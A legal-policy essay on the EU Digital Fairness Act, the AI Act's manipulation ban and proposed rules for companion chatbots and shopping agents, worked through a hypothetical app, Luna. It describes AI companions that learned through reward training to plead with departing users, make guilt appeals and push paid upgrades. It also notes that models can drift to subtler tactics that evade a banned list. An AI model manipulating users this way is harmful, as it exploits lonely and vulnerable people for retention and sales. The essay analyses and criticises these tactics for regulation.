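| Article 26 | Software that concludes contracts for consumers | That the trader broke a specific duty, such as disclosing a conflict of interest |

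Article 10 borrows its main wording from the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface, not only to platforms. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* reports that the ten patterns would bring the blacklist to 62 entries, twice its original length. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten as they stood in a leaked draft. They include making it much harder to cancel than to sign up, presenting refusing an offer as the wrong choice, constantly pressing consumers to change a decision they have already made, and sending notifications that falsely suggest someone has contacted them.

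The Commission could extend this part of the list by delegated act, using powers the legislators give it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this but think the power should cover the whole blacklist, since new tricks also appear offline. A company might instead object that outright bans are essential enough that Parliament and the Council should decide them. The objection has some force here, because the Commission would both write new entries and impose fines for breaking them.

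#### Are chatbots covered?

Companion chatbots fall most clearly under Article 17. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work* that Article 17 recognises "certain AI interactions", alongside autoplay and endless scrolling, as features that can encourage compulsive use. The proposal also states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Until now, that interpretation rested on the Commission's non-binding guidance.

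*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a duty on companies to let users disable features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be foreseen to do so. Including foreseeable effects makes the duty easier to enforce against behaviour that a model learned in training, because the authority would not have to prove that anyone planned it. But the duty is modest, since an app could keep showing pleading messages to every user who never finds the setting to turn them off.

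An off switch would also help investigators. To offer one, the provider must build a version of its companion that doesn't try to stop users from leaving. A fair comparison requires that same version, so the provider could no longer say that a trial was impractical.

It is less certain whether Article 10 covers what a chatbot writes. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including apps, so a chatbot is an interface if the new act follows that definition. A company could still argue that the interface is the window and the buttons, and that the model's sentences are content. The authority's best reply is that Article 10 also covers how a trader operates an interface, and a chatbot operates by writing sentences. Legislators could settle this by mentioning conversational systems in the article.

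The Commission has gone further for children in a separate proposal, the KIDS Act of September 2026. It would require companions and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that providers would have to predict where attachment turns into dependency, which nobody can do precisely. He considers a bot that gets upset when the child leaves to be a grey area.

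The same proposal contains a much simpler rule, under which chatbots may not by default reuse what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. An official can test this by telling the chatbot something on Monday and asking about it on Tuesday. The exception is needed because a chatbot that can't use what a child said about suicidal thoughts one day may fail to help the next.

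#### Does the burden of proof move?

The proposal reduces what an authority has to prove, but it does not appear to reverse the burden of proof in general, as BEUC had wanted. Under Article 5(4)(c), a breach of any of the new digital duties is automatically unfair, so an authority that finds no off switch doesn't have to show that its absence changed a decision. Article 29 prohibits conduct that undermines compliance with those duties, including through interface design.

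Breaches of some of the new rules are hard to prove because they depend on what the trader knew. The ban on personalised prices that may harm vulnerable consumers applies only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is vulnerable, and traders need not collect extra data to find out. A provider whose model had inferred that a customer was desperate could argue that nobody at the company knew. The same defence arises when a chatbot exploits a user's bereavement. It would be better to define knowledge to include what the trader's system has inferred and acted on.

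#### The new definition of vulnerability

The proposal would also change the UCPD's grounds of vulnerability. It would keep age and credulity, replace infirmity with disability, and add a ground for people whose misfortune or situation is grave enough to impair their judgement. The new ground comes from the directive's own rules on aggressive practices, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out.

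Scholars and campaigners disagree about whether this is progress. Sibony and colleagues consider it a useful clarification, since people can now be vulnerable because of their circumstances, not only because they belong to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, discusses it under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". She mentions exhaustion and loneliness among the things that change how people respond to pressure.

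Both are right, but about different people. A recently widowed woman has a much better claim to protection under the new wording than under the old, but a man swayed by praise at midnight after a bad day has no claim under it, because a bad day is not a grave misfortune. Since AI can exploit small weaknesses as well as large ones, requiring a grave misfortune excludes much of what is new about personalised persuasion.

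#### Agents that shop for you

Articles 26 and 27 cover software that can make decisions with legal effect for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at William Fry, explains the main duties. On first use, consumers must choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the consumer chose. Financial services are excluded.

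Dolejš reports that Christoph Busch, a German law professor, calls these articles the most innovative part of the proposal and thinks the disclosure duty will stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". Busch has a stake in the proposal because the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work.

The experiment on book buyers gives some reason for doubt, since warnings and "Sponsored" labels barely weakened the chatbot's influence. A customer who has just heard five good reasons to buy a blender will probably confirm the purchase even if the agent then mentions a commission. The duty is still useful because it stops an agent from spending money on a sponsor's product without asking, but it does little about how the agent describes the alternatives.

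These articles do not cover a companion app that only persuades, because the user buys the upgrade himself and the app does not conclude a contract on his behalf.

### What the critics want changed

Most of the criticism concerns the off switch. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the social democratic MEP Katarina Barley wants addictive features off by default. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the proposal for her group, expects a new "silly cookie banner" and says the tech companies had asked for exactly this approach. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, replied that many adults like such features, such as the daily streaks that keep them learning a language.

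Her example is fair, but people sign up for streaks knowing what they are, so it doesn't extend to an AI companion that acts hurt when users say goodbye. *Wind Tre* is a better comparison. In that case, the Court of Justice thought customers were unlikely to turn off a phone service they had never heard of. Few users know that their companion behaves differently when they say goodbye, and lonely users may be the least inclined to look for the setting that turns this off.

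According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission considered switching these features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models. She also fears that companies will defend a manipulative feature as lawful because users could have switched it off. The final text should expressly rule out this defence.

Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, makes a similar complaint about the whole proposal, which he thinks is too soft on addictive design and personalised advertising. DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), written before the proposal appeared, recommended a stronger general clause, with a standard of "digital professional diligence" that a company would breach by exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability. That would cover the man persuaded by praise, but an authority would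 still have to prove in each case that the company had exploited the consumer's vulnerability.

Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, take a more favourable view. They think the act could combine consumer protection with fair competition and legal certainty, provided authorities enforce it consistently.

Industry groups object that the proposal goes too far. Two trade bodies for games companies called the planned limits on loot boxes, virtual currencies and features that keep players playing "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate" (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026, *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate*). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, complains that the proposal duplicates current law (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). Before the proposal was published, the association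 had asked for better enforcement of existing rules instead (Peters, *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*).

The association is partly right. Even Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing consumer law often prohibits deceptive design. But the new list makes violations easier to prove, which more vigorous enforcement of a general test would not.

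Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply twelve months after the act enters into force. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, so companies are unlikely to face these duties before 2028.

### Banning what the system produces

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and this ban requires no proof of distorted decisions or significant harm. It covers a provider whose system is intended to make such images or foreseeably does so because it lacks adequate safeguards.

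The second alternative is useful in manipulation cases because it avoids the dispute over "purposefully". A provider could no longer defend itself by saying that its model had learned the behaviour in training. It would have to show what it had done to prevent that behaviour. The rule is also fairer than strict liability, since a provider with good safeguards would not be responsible for a rare, strange conversation.

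Copying the rest is harder. An official who sees the image knows what it shows, and usually only has to establish whether the person consented. But "Don't leave me" is manipulation when it comes from a companion app designed to sell something, and good dialogue when it comes from a game character in a story the user asked for. A ban on conversational tactics would therefore have to describe the situation as well as the words.

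Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover would also be hard to defend for a list of banned tactics. The legislators considered the images seriously harmful in themselves, but not every guilt appeal is seriously harmful. The list should therefore carry lower maximum fines or belong to consumer law.

### Four ways to write the rule

Legislators could leave the AI Act's manipulation ban as it is, with a test based on effects. They could keep that test but measure the effect on the average member of the group the system selected. They could let an authority presume distortion after it has repeatedly observed a suspicious tactic, unless the provider disproves it with its own trials and records. Or they could ban particular conversational tactics outright.

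| Design | Cost of proof | Harmless conduct it would catch | How a company could get round it | Rights of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present effects test | Very high | Very little | Keep each customer's loss small | Strong |
| Effect on the targeted group | High, but lower for personalised systems | Little | Let the model select users by cues nobody can name | Strong, if the authority defines the group in advance |
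| Rebuttable presumption | Moderate, and shared with the provider | Some, mainly at small companies that cannot run large trials | Run weak trials, or behave better when officials test | Acceptable for orders, doubtful for large fines |
| List of banned tactics | Low | Role play, safety checks and other exceptions the drafters forget | Move to a tactic that is not on the list | Strong, if the wording is precise |

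A list is by far the easiest form of rule to enforce. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, the five ordinary companion apps answered 37% of goodbyes with a manipulative tactic. An official who said goodbye to such an app 50 times would expect to collect about 19 examples in an afternoon. An authority that has to prove an effect needs the company's data or a study with thousands of participants.

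The list is also the form most likely to penalise companies that have done nothing wrong. Suppose a user who has talked about suicide types "goodbye". A good chatbot should ask whether he is safe, but a rule against delaying people who want to leave would punish the company for that question. Drafters can write exceptions for safety and for fiction the user requested, but every exception gives the company something to argue about. *Purely Creative* was a strong precedent because the Court refused to read any exception into the list entry.

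Evasion is a bigger problem with AI than with a shop, because training can produce a way round the list without anyone at the company looking for one. If the provider rewards the model for keeping users and penalises guilt appeals, training will favour whatever works next best. In De Freitas's experiment the next tactic worked better, since hinting at a secret kept people much longer than pleading. When Williams, Carroll and colleagues filtered out manipulative answers during training, they sometimes got subtler ones. The Commission could add the new tactic to the list by delegated act, but that would take months, and a provider may update its model every few weeks.

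A presumption works better here because it does not depend on exact wording. Its weakness is that a provider could try to rebut it with poor evidence, such as a small trial that finds no significant difference. The rule should therefore require the trial to exclude an effect above a set size, not merely fail to detect one.

Suppose the limit is half a percentage point and about 5% of users subscribe. If the suspect message really has no effect, the provider needs about

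(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005² ≈ 30,000 users

in each group to have an 80% chance of showing it. A large provider can manage this in a day. An app with 8,000 users never can, however innocent it is.

That is unfair, and it is one reason to limit the presumption to orders. A small company loses little if it only has to remove a message it cannot justify. Human rights law allows presumptions only within reasonable limits, and one that a small company has no practical means of rebutting should not lead to a heavy fine.

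The group test has none of these drawbacks, but it only prevents the average from hiding a system's effect on a few susceptible users. The authority still has to prove everything else.

### The companion app that sells to people who are leaving

Luna, a hypothetical companion app, has two million users. When a user says good night, Luna often answers, "Already? I waited all day for you." If the user stays, Luna apologises for being needy and offers an upgrade for €60 a year "so that we never have to stop". The model learned these lines because the company rewarded it for renewals and sales. Nobody at the company wrote them.

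#### Under the present test

The authority can easily record the guilt appeals, but must then answer the company's argument that it did not manipulate anyone "purposefully". To prove distortion, the authority needs evidence like the trial in the worked example, in which the appeal raised subscriptions by 1.2 percentage points. It must also argue that this increase reflects an appreciably impaired ability to decide.

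The case then fails for almost every customer, because paying €60 for a service they use is not significant harm. The authority could still act for users who became seriously dependent or spent their savings on extras, but it would have to find them. Luna would probably continue to plead with everybody else.

#### With the targeted group as the yardstick

If the logs show that Luna pleads mostly with users who have mentioned being lonely, the authority can measure the effect on a typical member of that group. The trial will probably show a much larger effect there than across all users, which would make distortion easier to prove.

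Loneliness does not increase the harm, because a lonely user who pays €60 has lost the same amount as anyone else. This design would change the outcome only if the lonely users also repeatedly bought upgrades, so that the authority could add up what each had paid.

#### With a presumption

Here the authority could say good night to the chatbot 200 times under several identities and count its pleas to stay and the offers that follow them. Once the authority has shown a pattern, the company must produce its trials, its prompts and its records of what it rewarded the model for.

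The company might argue that the guilt appeal adds nothing, because an honest reminder of the upgrade's benefits sells nearly as well. The difference in the worked trial was only 0.3 points, but the confidence interval reached 0.9, so the trial would not show that the difference is below a limit of half a point. With two million users, the company could run a bigger trial. If that trial shows the difference is below the limit, the authority has to accept the result or find other evidence.

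Even with a presumption of distortion, the AI Act's harm condition would still apply, and presuming significant harm from a €60 purchase would be absurd. The presumption would therefore work much better in consumer law, where the authority could order an end to Luna's pleading without proving any loss.

#### With a list

The Commission's proposed list of ten patterns could cover some of Luna's conduct but not the bedtime plea that started the complaint. If Luna sulks after a user declines the upgrade, it may be presenting the refusal as the wrong choice. If it sends a notification the next morning that reads "Luna is waiting for you", that may falsely suggest that someone has contacted the user. But a single plea at bedtime is hardly constant pressure to change a decision.

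If legislators added an entry on guilt appeals to the list, Luna's next version would probably switch to another tactic, such as saying, "Before you go, there's something I never told you." It would be better to bar the app, whatever its wording, from offering a user anything for sale once he has said he wants to leave, unless he asks or starts a new conversation. This would adapt the old rule on door-to-door sellers to software.

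An official can check compliance by reading transcripts, without deciding what counts as guilt. The rule does not restrict fiction or prevent a chatbot from asking a suicidal user whether he is safe. It also removes the immediate reward for keeping users from leaving. The company could still make its offer at the start of the next evening, but that would be an ordinary sales pitch.

The rule wouldn't stop Luna from pleading with people just to keep them online, which also makes money if the app sells advertising or charges by the message. The presumption would have to cover those pleas, backed by an order to use the neutral goodbye. Fines for significant harm would still require full proof under the AI Act.

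The entry on sales belongs in the new part of the consumer blacklist, because Luna is a commercial product and the Commission could extend that part without a new law. Nobody would then have to prove that the sale of a €60 upgrade caused serious harm.
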